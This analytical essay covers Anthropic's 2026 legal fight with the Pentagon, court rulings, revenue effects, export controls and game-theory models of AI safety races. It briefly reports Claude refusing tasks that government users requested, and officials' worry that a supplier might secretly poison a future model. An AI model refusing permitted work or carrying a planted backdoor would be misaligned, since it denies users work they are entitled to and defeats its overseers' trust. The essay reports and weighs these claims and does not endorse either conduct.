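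On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked everything Anthropic had challenged in California, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act while it considered the case. The D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies. Defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

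### The California ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had publicly debated how far the government should use advanced AI for surveillance and war.

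Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

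The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found that it had not shown this. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years, and no official had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Officials also didn't behave as if they feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

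Michael's technical argument also failed. He had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but a deployed model doesn't change by itself, Anthropic has no access to it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. That worry has some basis, because nobody can yet inspect everything a model has learned, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic.

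Lin also found serious procedural errors. The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before punishing it and did not discuss milder measures, though the 2010 law requires it to. The Pentagon's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

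Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and had filed a brief for the government. But Lin left the Pentagon free to remove Claude through ordinary purchasing decisions, which would end most of that uncertainty. The government argued that such decisions would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum had not raised this concern, and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to address it.

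### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups as different as retired military officers and Catholic theologians, and only one, Thayer's, supporting the government.

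The judges disagreed over whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that Congress passed the act to stop hostile states and other bad actors. The majority instead looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA reports that the majority relied on the ordinary meanings of the act's words. To "manipulate" is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, a supplier that designs a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the design to deny its use, however good the supplier's reasons.

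The majority also needed some evidence that Anthropic might do this to the Pentagon. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the judges cited restrictions built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

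Lin had given similar incidents little weight. In the refusals she examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, not the government one, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. In another case, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but the company had done nothing to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object.

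But Katsas raised a stronger argument at the hearing in May. He said the military would soon need newer models and that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Evidence that Anthropic can't alter a deployed model doesn't address this concern. The Pentagon could test the next version and reject it, as Lin pointed out, but it would then have to keep using an older model or find another supplier at short notice.

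On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. In its April order, the court had already attributed the exclusion to a refusal by Anthropic, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. It deferred to the Pentagon on national security far more than Lin had.

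Henderson had told the lawyers in May that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". In her dissent she wrote that the act targets "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had set out its limits openly in a contract. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a risk.

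The wording partly supports each side. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" imply bad intent, and courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the terms before it. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests the others may not require malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary and argued that the record of Congress's debates points to a narrower purpose.

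### What the rulings protect

The two cases left the government's four actions in different positions:

| Action | What it banned | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | Use of Anthropic's technology by every federal agency | Lin ruled that agencies could not lawfully carry it out |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic | Unlawful, as the government conceded |
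| Designation under the 2010 law, March 3 | Anthropic's products in Pentagon national security systems | Unlawful under Lin's ruling |
| Exclusion under the 2018 act, March 3 | Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for it | In force, with a rehearing request pending |

Neither court held that the government may punish a company for its opinions, but they disagreed about whether it had done so. A supplier that criticises the military's plans for AI therefore has a good case if it can prove that it was punished for the criticism. Officials who punish the next company may be more careful about what they post, which would make retaliation harder to prove.

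Neither court gave suppliers a right to keep government business. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and her ruling lets agencies end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets the Pentagon forbid its other suppliers to use Anthropic's product in their Pentagon work. A use restriction written openly into a contract can be enough to justify this ban.

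The two accounts of motive also imply different penalties for keeping a safety commitment. If Lin is right, much of the punishment was for arguing in public, and a company that refused quietly might have lost only its own contract. She even inferred from a government filing that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27. Hegseth's ultimatum is good evidence against that inference, because it had offered Anthropic that way out three days earlier. If the D.C. Circuit is right, refusing quietly would not have helped. It would also weaken the commitment, because customers and staff can't hold a company to a restriction they have never heard of.

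Some of the damage may extend beyond what either court allowed. The exclusion covers only Pentagon work, but after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome told contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude in one department and bans it in another has to prove that the two never mix, so many may find it simpler to ban it everywhere.

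### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

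The court had not decided the request by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction, since federal appeals courts turn down most such requests. But Anthropic's chances are probably better than usual, because one judge dissented and a trial court reached the opposite result on a parallel law. If the judges refuse, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

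### The June export controls

In June 2026 the government used a different power, imposing export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline. The controls have since ended. They came only four months after Trump's order, so it is natural to suspect they were another punishment.

The export controls are a poor fit for the definition of a penalty for a safety commitment. Export controls normally restrict a technology because of what it can do in the wrong hands, and accepting all lawful military uses would not have made either of Anthropic's models less powerful. A government worried about dangerous models may sometimes have to stop a company from offering one, and many people who want binding safety rules would give it that power. Security experts objected to the controls, but even a mistaken safety measure is not necessarily a punishment.

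The timing does not rule out a mixed motive. Officials who already distrusted Anthropic may have acted faster, or accepted weaker evidence of danger, than they would have with another company. The clearest test would be how they treat an equally capable model from a competitor that has accepted the Pentagon's terms. If they restrict it in the same way, the June controls were probably a safety measure, but if they leave it alone, the case for retaliation becomes much stronger.

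### Proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress have proposed barring the government from retaliating against companies that set safety limits on their products. This would protect other companies as well as Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin's court that other government contractors feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

How much such a law would help depends on how it defines retaliation. If it covered only punishment for speech, it would add little to the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit's majority could still have ruled as it did, because it found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term. To change that result, Congress would have to protect companies that refuse a contract term, or amend the 2018 act so that a supply-chain risk requires hostile intent, which Henderson thinks the act already requires.

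Neither change would have to force the military to buy a product it doesn't want. Congress could let the Pentagon decline to use a restricted product itself but forbid it to exclude the product from other contractors' work merely because of the restriction. The military would object that a contractor might then build Claude into a weapons system and bring Anthropic's limits with it. To address this, Congress could let the Pentagon require each contractor to deliver a system free of such limits, and let the contractor decide which model can meet that requirement. The president could veto such a bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.

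## What the dispute cost Anthropic and what it gained

In March 2026 Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told a federal court that the government's actions could cut the company's revenue that year by "multiple billions of dollars". By the summer Anthropic was earning more in three months than it had in all of 2025. This growth doesn't prove Rao wrong, because a company can lose customers and still grow quickly, and because a judge suspended most of the government's actions less than three weeks after Anthropic sued.

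### The losses Anthropic claimed in court

In a declaration quoted in the Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, Rao estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of Anthropic's 2026 revenue were at risk if customers concluded that they only had to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. Rao expected a much larger loss if many of them decided that any dealings with Anthropic could endanger their government contracts. Rao thought defence contractors would be the most cautious, and that Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from them and from others that depend on the Pentagon.

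Rao's team reached "multiple billions" by adjusting for how likely each customer was to take the broader view. Suppose a group of customers due to spend $4 billion had a 50% chance of taking that view and would halve its spending if it did. That group would add $1 billion to the estimate. The total depends heavily on these probabilities, which Rao did not state.

The Standard lists more specific figures from two other executives. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly income from continuing contracts) from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. Anthropic had expected total public-sector revenue of more than $500 million a year in 2026, and billions within five years. Ramasamy warned that the 2026 figure could shrink substantially or disappear if defence contractors cut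 ties with the company.

Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, described losses among other customers. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected future business. The dispute also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million one. Customers also delayed deals worth $80 million because they wanted the right to cancel. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about being associated with it.

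The paused contract and the deals held up over cancellation rights total $95 million, about 0.6% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Even if none of Smith's examples overlap, they total about $380 million, or 2.3% of that quarter's revenue. These percentages probably overstate the damage, because some of the contracts would have run for a year or more and some of the customers may have signed later.

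### How far the claims can be trusted

Anthropic had good reason to stress its losses in court, because a company that asks for urgent relief has to show that it will suffer serious harm without it. Four days before the company sued, Amodei had told customers that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. He and Rao could both be right, but each emphasised the part that suited his audience. Amodei was describing what the designation legally covered, and Rao was describing how customers might react out of fear.

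The specific examples deserve more trust than the forecast because the executives gave them in court declarations, the government could have challenged them, and other evidence is consistent with them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that contractors had begun to reassess their reliance on Claude and many were looking to end it. Trade associations told the court that some of their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen. An article republished by LightSource reported in March that defence contractors were dropping Claude, and quoted one person whose companies were interpreting the Pentagon's requirements very strictly.

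The dispute also affected other companies. Figma, which makes design software, had used Claude to build AI features for products it sells to federal agencies. In May it told investors that the dispute could harm those sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). If Figma replaced Claude in its government products, it might well replace it everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions. Anthropic would then lose commercial revenue that officials had not targeted.

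Nobody can test Rao's broad estimate directly, because it assumed the government's actions would stand, and Judge Lin found in August that her March injunction had limited their immediate effects. The narrow estimate has held up better, because the exclusion from Pentagon work stayed in force. In June, Fortune reported that the Pentagon had been moving its work off Claude and had announced it would no longer depend on a single AI provider. Anthropic might therefore never regain its former share of the work, even if its relations with the Pentagon improve.

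Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the February actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Investors can sue a company that describes a loss as merely possible when it has already happened. The word "may", seven months after Trump's order, therefore suggests that the losses so far were small compared with the company's total revenue. They could have been a few hundred million dollars, but probably not several billion.

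### What investors said and what they did

Rao feared that investors would do as much damage as customers. Over the weekend after Trump's order, a major investor told Rao that the Pentagon had contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude, and that those companies were worried. Another investor forwarded a market analysis that called the designation a "sanction" and claimed that federal contractors could not do business with Anthropic. The analysis overstated the law, but contractors that believed it would still stop doing business with Anthropic.

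In Rao's account, these fears could reinforce each other, because investors avoid companies that are losing customers and customers avoid companies that seem to be struggling to raise money. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion in outside capital and still could not pay for its computing power from revenue. If capital became more expensive, the company would buy less computing power, its models would fall behind, and more customers would leave.

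Anthropic's investors disagreed about how much danger the dispute posed to the company. Mathews (2026) interviewed six of them for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds was disappointed that the dispute had become public but expected little damage from losing "really just one contract", worth about 1% of annual revenue. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the company to gain overall, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't gain.

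Larger shareholders had more influence and were more careful in public. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth, Mathews reported, citing Semafor. Two of Anthropic's main venture investors, Lightspeed and ICONIQ, contacted other shareholders to look for a solution. None of this shows that investors pressed Amodei to give way. But Amazon had its own government business to protect, so its interests differed from those of a small fund that had invested only in Anthropic.

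The spiral Rao described did not begin. In late May Anthropic raised $65 billion in a round that six firms led jointly, including ICONIQ and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Rao said in the announcement that the money would help Anthropic meet "historic demand" (GIC, 2026). Matt Jacobson of ICONIQ told Semafor that growth early in the year had run well ahead of expectations, and that his firm had wondered how Anthropic would find enough computing power to keep up.

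The share sale in November was the clearest sign that the broad threat had failed. Hegseth had said in February that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that seven technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Google and Microsoft both sell to the Pentagon, and they are unlikely to have bought the shares so openly if they expected to lose that business. Five of the seven also sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, so they had a commercial reason to help it grow whatever they thought of the dispute.

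### The rush to Claude

The Pentagon's deal with OpenAI led many consumers to delete ChatGPT. On Saturday, February 28, US users deleted the app 295% more often than on the day before, according to the app tracker Sensor Tower (2026). The weekend was not the main cause of the increase, since daily deletions from that Saturday through Tuesday, March 3, averaged about three times their level over the previous 30 days.

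At the same time, Claude took first place from ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store, as Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026) reported on March 2. Anthropic said it had more new sign-ups that Monday than on any earlier day, according to Mathews. The organisers of QuitGPT, a campaign to persuade people to give up ChatGPT, claimed 2.5 million participants.

These figures are better evidence of anger than of lost revenue. If one ChatGPT user in a thousand deletes the app on a normal day, a 295% rise means about four in a thousand did so that Saturday. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and users can reinstall it in seconds. QuitGPT's total came from its organisers and may include people who only signed a pledge or shared a post. Even if 2.5 million people did leave, they would be less than 1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

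The gain in revenue was probably modest as well. At $20 a month, a common price for a basic subscription, Anthropic would need 625,000 new paying customers to replace the $150 million a year that Ramasamy expected it to lose from Pentagon contracts. That is a quarter of the total QuitGPT claimed. If 5% of the people in that total bought a Claude subscription and kept it for a year, Anthropic would receive $30 million in revenue. New subscribers also use computing power, which was already scarce at the company that spring.

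### Whether the new users stayed

Some of the change lasted at least a few weeks. The app data firm Apptopia (2026) found in March that Claude was keeping more of its users than before, and that no chatbot app had more than half of US daily use. Six months earlier, ChatGPT had held close to a supermajority. Goya's first-time buyers, by contrast, had mostly disappeared within a month. But chatbots can lose their gains too, as the AI search app Perplexity did when it fell from about 6% of US use in October 2025 to below 2% by March.

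ChatGPT had begun losing market share before the dispute. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported the decline on February 5, more than three weeks before Trump's order, and named Google's Gemini as one of the main gainers. Anthropic had also advertised Claude during the Super Bowl on February 8, and its growth was already surprising its investors.

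The timing still suggests that politics caused the first surge. A three-week-old advertisement cannot explain why deletions of a rival's app tripled over one weekend, and people rarely notice gradual product improvements all at once. The dispute explains much less about who was using Claude by the summer. Someone who installed it in protest may have stayed because it worked well, and might have tried it a few months later anyway.

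A comparison with Gemini would help separate these causes. Gemini was also taking users from ChatGPT, but Google had no public fight with the Pentagon on the same scale. If Claude and Gemini had been gaining users at similar rates before February 27 and Claude then grew faster, the difference would be a rough estimate of the political effect. The comparison would work best for March and April, because new model releases would soon distort it.

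Business customers matter more to Anthropic's revenue, but Smith's list names only companies that hesitated. Other companies may have chosen Claude because Anthropic had shown that it would keep its word under pressure, but they would have no reason to announce it. The court record is also likely to omit such gains, because Anthropic was trying to prove harm.

### Revenue, valuation and money raised

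Anthropic's annualised revenue (current revenue projected over a full year) rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May, according to Particle News. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts reported first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz put at 45% above the previous quarter. That implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter and a total of roughly $33 billion for all three.

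Anthropic began trading in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). CBS News reported that the public offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO to date. The private sale and some extra shares brought the total to $119.5 billion (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026). Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of it.

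| 2026 | Annualised revenue | Valuation | Valuation divided by revenue | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | $14 billion | $380 billion | 27 | $30 billion |
| May | $47 billion | $965 billion | 21 | $65 billion |
| November | $67 billion (third quarter times four) | $1.5 trillion | 22 | $119.5 billion |

Investors paid $27 for each dollar of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February and $21 in May. A political discount could explain part of that fall, but investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows, because it has less room left to grow. The ratio also did not fall further after the government took two of Anthropic's models offline in June. These ratios are therefore weak evidence of a large political discount, though they don't rule out a small one.

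Even a 2% discount on the new shares because of political risk would have cost Anthropic about $2.4 billion, about six times the value of all the deals on Smith's list. The dispute may therefore have done most of its damage by raising Anthropic's cost of capital, which is also the hardest damage to see.

### Why growth can hide a penalty

If the dispute lowered third-quarter revenue by 5%, Anthropic would have lost nearly $900 million of the about $17.7 billion it would otherwise have earned. That is more than twice the total of Smith's list.

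Such a loss might not show up in the growth rate. If the dispute had reduced both second-quarter and third-quarter revenue by 5%, growth between the two quarters would still have been 45%. The loss would have slowed growth only when it began in March, and demand was rising so fast then that a difference of a few percentage points would have been impossible to notice.

The shortage of computing power makes the cost of the dispute even harder to calculate. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its product can give a departing customer's capacity to someone else, so it loses little money. Anthropic seems to have been in this position in the spring. It agreed to rent computing power from Elon Musk's company xAI for $1.25 billion a month, which Semafor said had solved the problem at least temporarily. Once capacity catches up with demand, each lost customer costs more, so the penalty could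 grow even if no more customers leave.

Anthropic's growth also made a fixed loss less serious. A loss of $3 billion would have equalled more than a fifth of its annualised revenue in February, but less than a twentieth by the third quarter. Rao's forecast was alarming in March, and a slower-growing company might never have recovered from such a loss. Anthropic could afford to hold out partly because its models were selling so well for other reasons, an advantage that a laboratory with weaker products would not have.

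Anthropic's largest loss may be future government revenue. Its annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers had quadrupled between December and January, and it had expected billions from them within five years. Government agencies change suppliers slowly, so a competitor that trains their staff and passes their security reviews in 2026 may keep the work for years after a court or a new administration lets Anthropic back in.

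### The cost of the June export controls

On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It told Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States (The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to make sure it complied. It believed the government had acted after learning of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Access returned on July 1, but the department never explained its decision, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

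Press reports on the controls give no estimate of the lost revenue, but we can work out a rough ceiling. At an annual rate of $47 billion, Anthropic earned about $129 million a day from all its products, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. Many customers could switch to its other models, which stayed on sale. If the two models brought in a fifth of revenue and Anthropic lost half of that, the loss would be about $230 million. The true figure could easily be smaller, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the order and few customers had probably come to depend on it.

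Anthropic may have lost more through damaged trust abroad. The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said the order was evidence that France needed "strategic autonomy", the Miami Herald reported, and shares in the French cloud company OVH rose to their highest level since 2023. Anthropic's rivals share this loss, because a French bank that worries about losing access to an American model has the same reason to avoid OpenAI's or Google's.

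Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Ban Forces AI Investors to Reckon With Political Risk* (2026) called the order an unprecedented intervention in a leading AI laboratory, after years in which the US government had controlled only chips. But five months later, investors bought Anthropic's shares at a valuation more than 50% above its May valuation. They either thought another order was unlikely or expected the company's growth to outweigh the damage from one.

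### What Anthropic told investors to expect

Anthropic described its political risks in unusual detail in its prospectus. It wrote that its public positions, its values and its executives' statements had attracted criticism from "influential political figures", according to Stanciuc. It said this could lead to investigations, selective application of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It also said it might face enforcement that rivals in a similar position would not.

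Unequal enforcement could be more damaging than a lost contract and much harder to prove, because a company may never learn why an official took three months to process a visa. A laboratory that depends on a small number of researchers, many of them foreign, could fall behind because of such delays even if it lost no sales. Outsiders would then probably attribute its decline to competition.

Some of the risks had already materialized. The prospectus lists an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, and the possible return of export controls. It also lists the White House's pre-release framework for AI models and possible antitrust scrutiny of Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Several of these risks would apply to any AI company of Anthropic's size, whatever its politics, so they are not penalties in themselves.

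Anthropic told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue despite these risks. Anyone who bought the shares in November had therefore been warned that the company might keep provoking the government, and will find it harder to complain later that it hid the cost of its positions.

### The first days of trading

The share price so far shows no clear sign of a political penalty. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading and at $88.91 on their second, a fall of about 8%. Dina attributed the drop to a sell-off spreading among AI companies.

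On the third day, November 23, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Drops 6.6% as AI-Complex Selling Hits Partners* (2026) also attributed the fall in Anthropic's shares to selling across the industry, but it measured the fall from that morning's opening price of $93.37. Measured from the previous close, as in an event study, the shares were down only about 2% by mid-afternoon. On the same website that day, Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, described AI infrastructure shares as surging and linked Anthropic's weakness to its governance and the supply of its shares.

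The two articles can't both be right about the industry, and neither presents a political attack as the cause. If Moadel is right about governance, investors may be valuing the shares lower because the founders and the trust can outvote them. That discount would be a cost of the structure meant to protect Anthropic's commitments, and shareholders would bear it even without further political attacks.

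Small political effects on Anthropic's share price will be hard to detect for some time. Brans and Scholtens found an average two-day loss of 1.1% after hostile posts. If a presidential attack had the same effect on Anthropic, it would cost shareholders about $16.5 billion at the offer valuation. The shares moved several times as much on their second day of trading, so a researcher could easily mistake such a fall for ordinary trading.

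## How competition weakens commitments without any political attack

Competition can weaken a safety commitment even if no official or customer objects to it. Researchers have modelled this pressure for at least a decade, and since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have both made parts of their safety policies depend on what rivals do.

### An example with two companies

Suppose companies A and B have made the same safety commitment. The table gives invented yearly profits in billions of dollars, with A's profit first.

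| | B keeps the commitment | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps it | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| A drops it | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

As with the two laboratories deciding whether to race, each company earns more by dropping the commitment whatever the other does. It earns 12 instead of 10 if the other keeps the commitment, and 8 instead of 6 if the other drops it. Both therefore drop it and earn 8 each, instead of the 10 each they would earn if both kept it.

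If customers, staff and investors reward any company that keeps the commitment with an extra 3, keeping it earns 13, against 12 for dropping it, when the rival keeps it, and 9 against 8 when the rival doesn't. Both companies therefore keep it. If a president then imposes a penalty of 2 on each company that keeps the commitment, those profits fall to 11 and 7, and dropping it is better again, even though the penalty is smaller than the reward. For companies to keep the commitment, the net premium (the reward minus the penalty) has to exceed 2, the amount a company would gain by dropping the commitment if there were no reward or penalty.

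The example assumes that the reward is the same whatever the rival does, but a reputation for caution is probably worth more when it is rare. Suppose a company receives the extra 3 only if it alone keeps the commitment. If B keeps it, A prefers to drop it (12 against 10), but if B drops it, A prefers to keep it (9 against 8). The market then ends up with only one of the two companies keeping the commitment. Such a premium can sustain a commitment at one laboratory without spreading it to the others, whereas Amodei's race to the top is supposed to spread it.

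The example also assumes that the companies choose only once. If they face the same choice every year, each can keep the commitment for as long as the other does. A company that drops it gains 2 in the first year but loses 2 in every later year, because the other company then drops it too and each earns 8 instead of 10. Dropping the commitment therefore leaves a company worse off unless it values next year's profit at less than half of this year's. But this cooperation works only if each company can see what the other is doing and expects to face the choice again. A company that expects the first to build self-improving AI to win permanently has much less reason to consider later years.

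### Models of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied how much safety a leading team would give up in a race. In their 2016 model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability, which measures how fast it could work without precautions. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which represents the chance that its AI avoids a disaster. Precautions slow the team down:

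score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. If its AI causes a disaster, every team gets nothing.

The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team hates to lose. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − enmity to everyone else. Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by some lead. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than that lead. It would then expect about (safety − lead), where safety is the leader's level, while staying behind is worth safety × (1 − enmity). The runner-up stays behind as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which is true when

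leader's safety ≤ lead ÷ enmity

The leader therefore chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%. Although its own technology and values haven't changed, the leader becomes more reckless because the runner-up is closer. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can increase when there are more teams or when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

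The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. This is roughly true of a pause but not of all safety work, since training a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* also points out that the disaster harms every team equally. By contrast, *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which careless developers work faster and avoid the cost of precautions but bear the risk themselves, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful. Laws that make companies pay for the harm they cause move the real race closer to this version, though no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

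*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a large danger may not stop a race by itself, because each company suffers the disaster whether it or a rival causes it. The two-company example can show why if we leave out the premium and the penalty and assume that a disaster costs both companies 5 as soon as either drops the commitment. If B has dropped it, A earns 1 by keeping it and 3 by dropping it. The disaster has lowered both figures by 5, so A still drops the commitment, however large the disaster is.

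But if B keeps the commitment, A earns 10 by keeping it too and only 7 by dropping it. It is therefore stable for both companies to keep the commitment or for both to drop it, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma (the structure of the original table, in which dropping the commitment always earns more). It argues that racing carries large risks for the racer too and makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, credible evidence that a rival is holding back could be enough to preserve a commitment, and nobody would have to pay a premium for it.

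### How the laboratories rewrote their promises

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company later described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

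Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from February 24, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will delay, but only for as long as it believes it has a "significant lead". If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

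These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That may well be the usual situation, since Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The policy closely matches the racing model, in which a company can be safe only if it has a long lead.

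Anthropic said that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen". So the company changed its promise because it expected the pressure, before the promise had forced it to stop. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A board member wrote that the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

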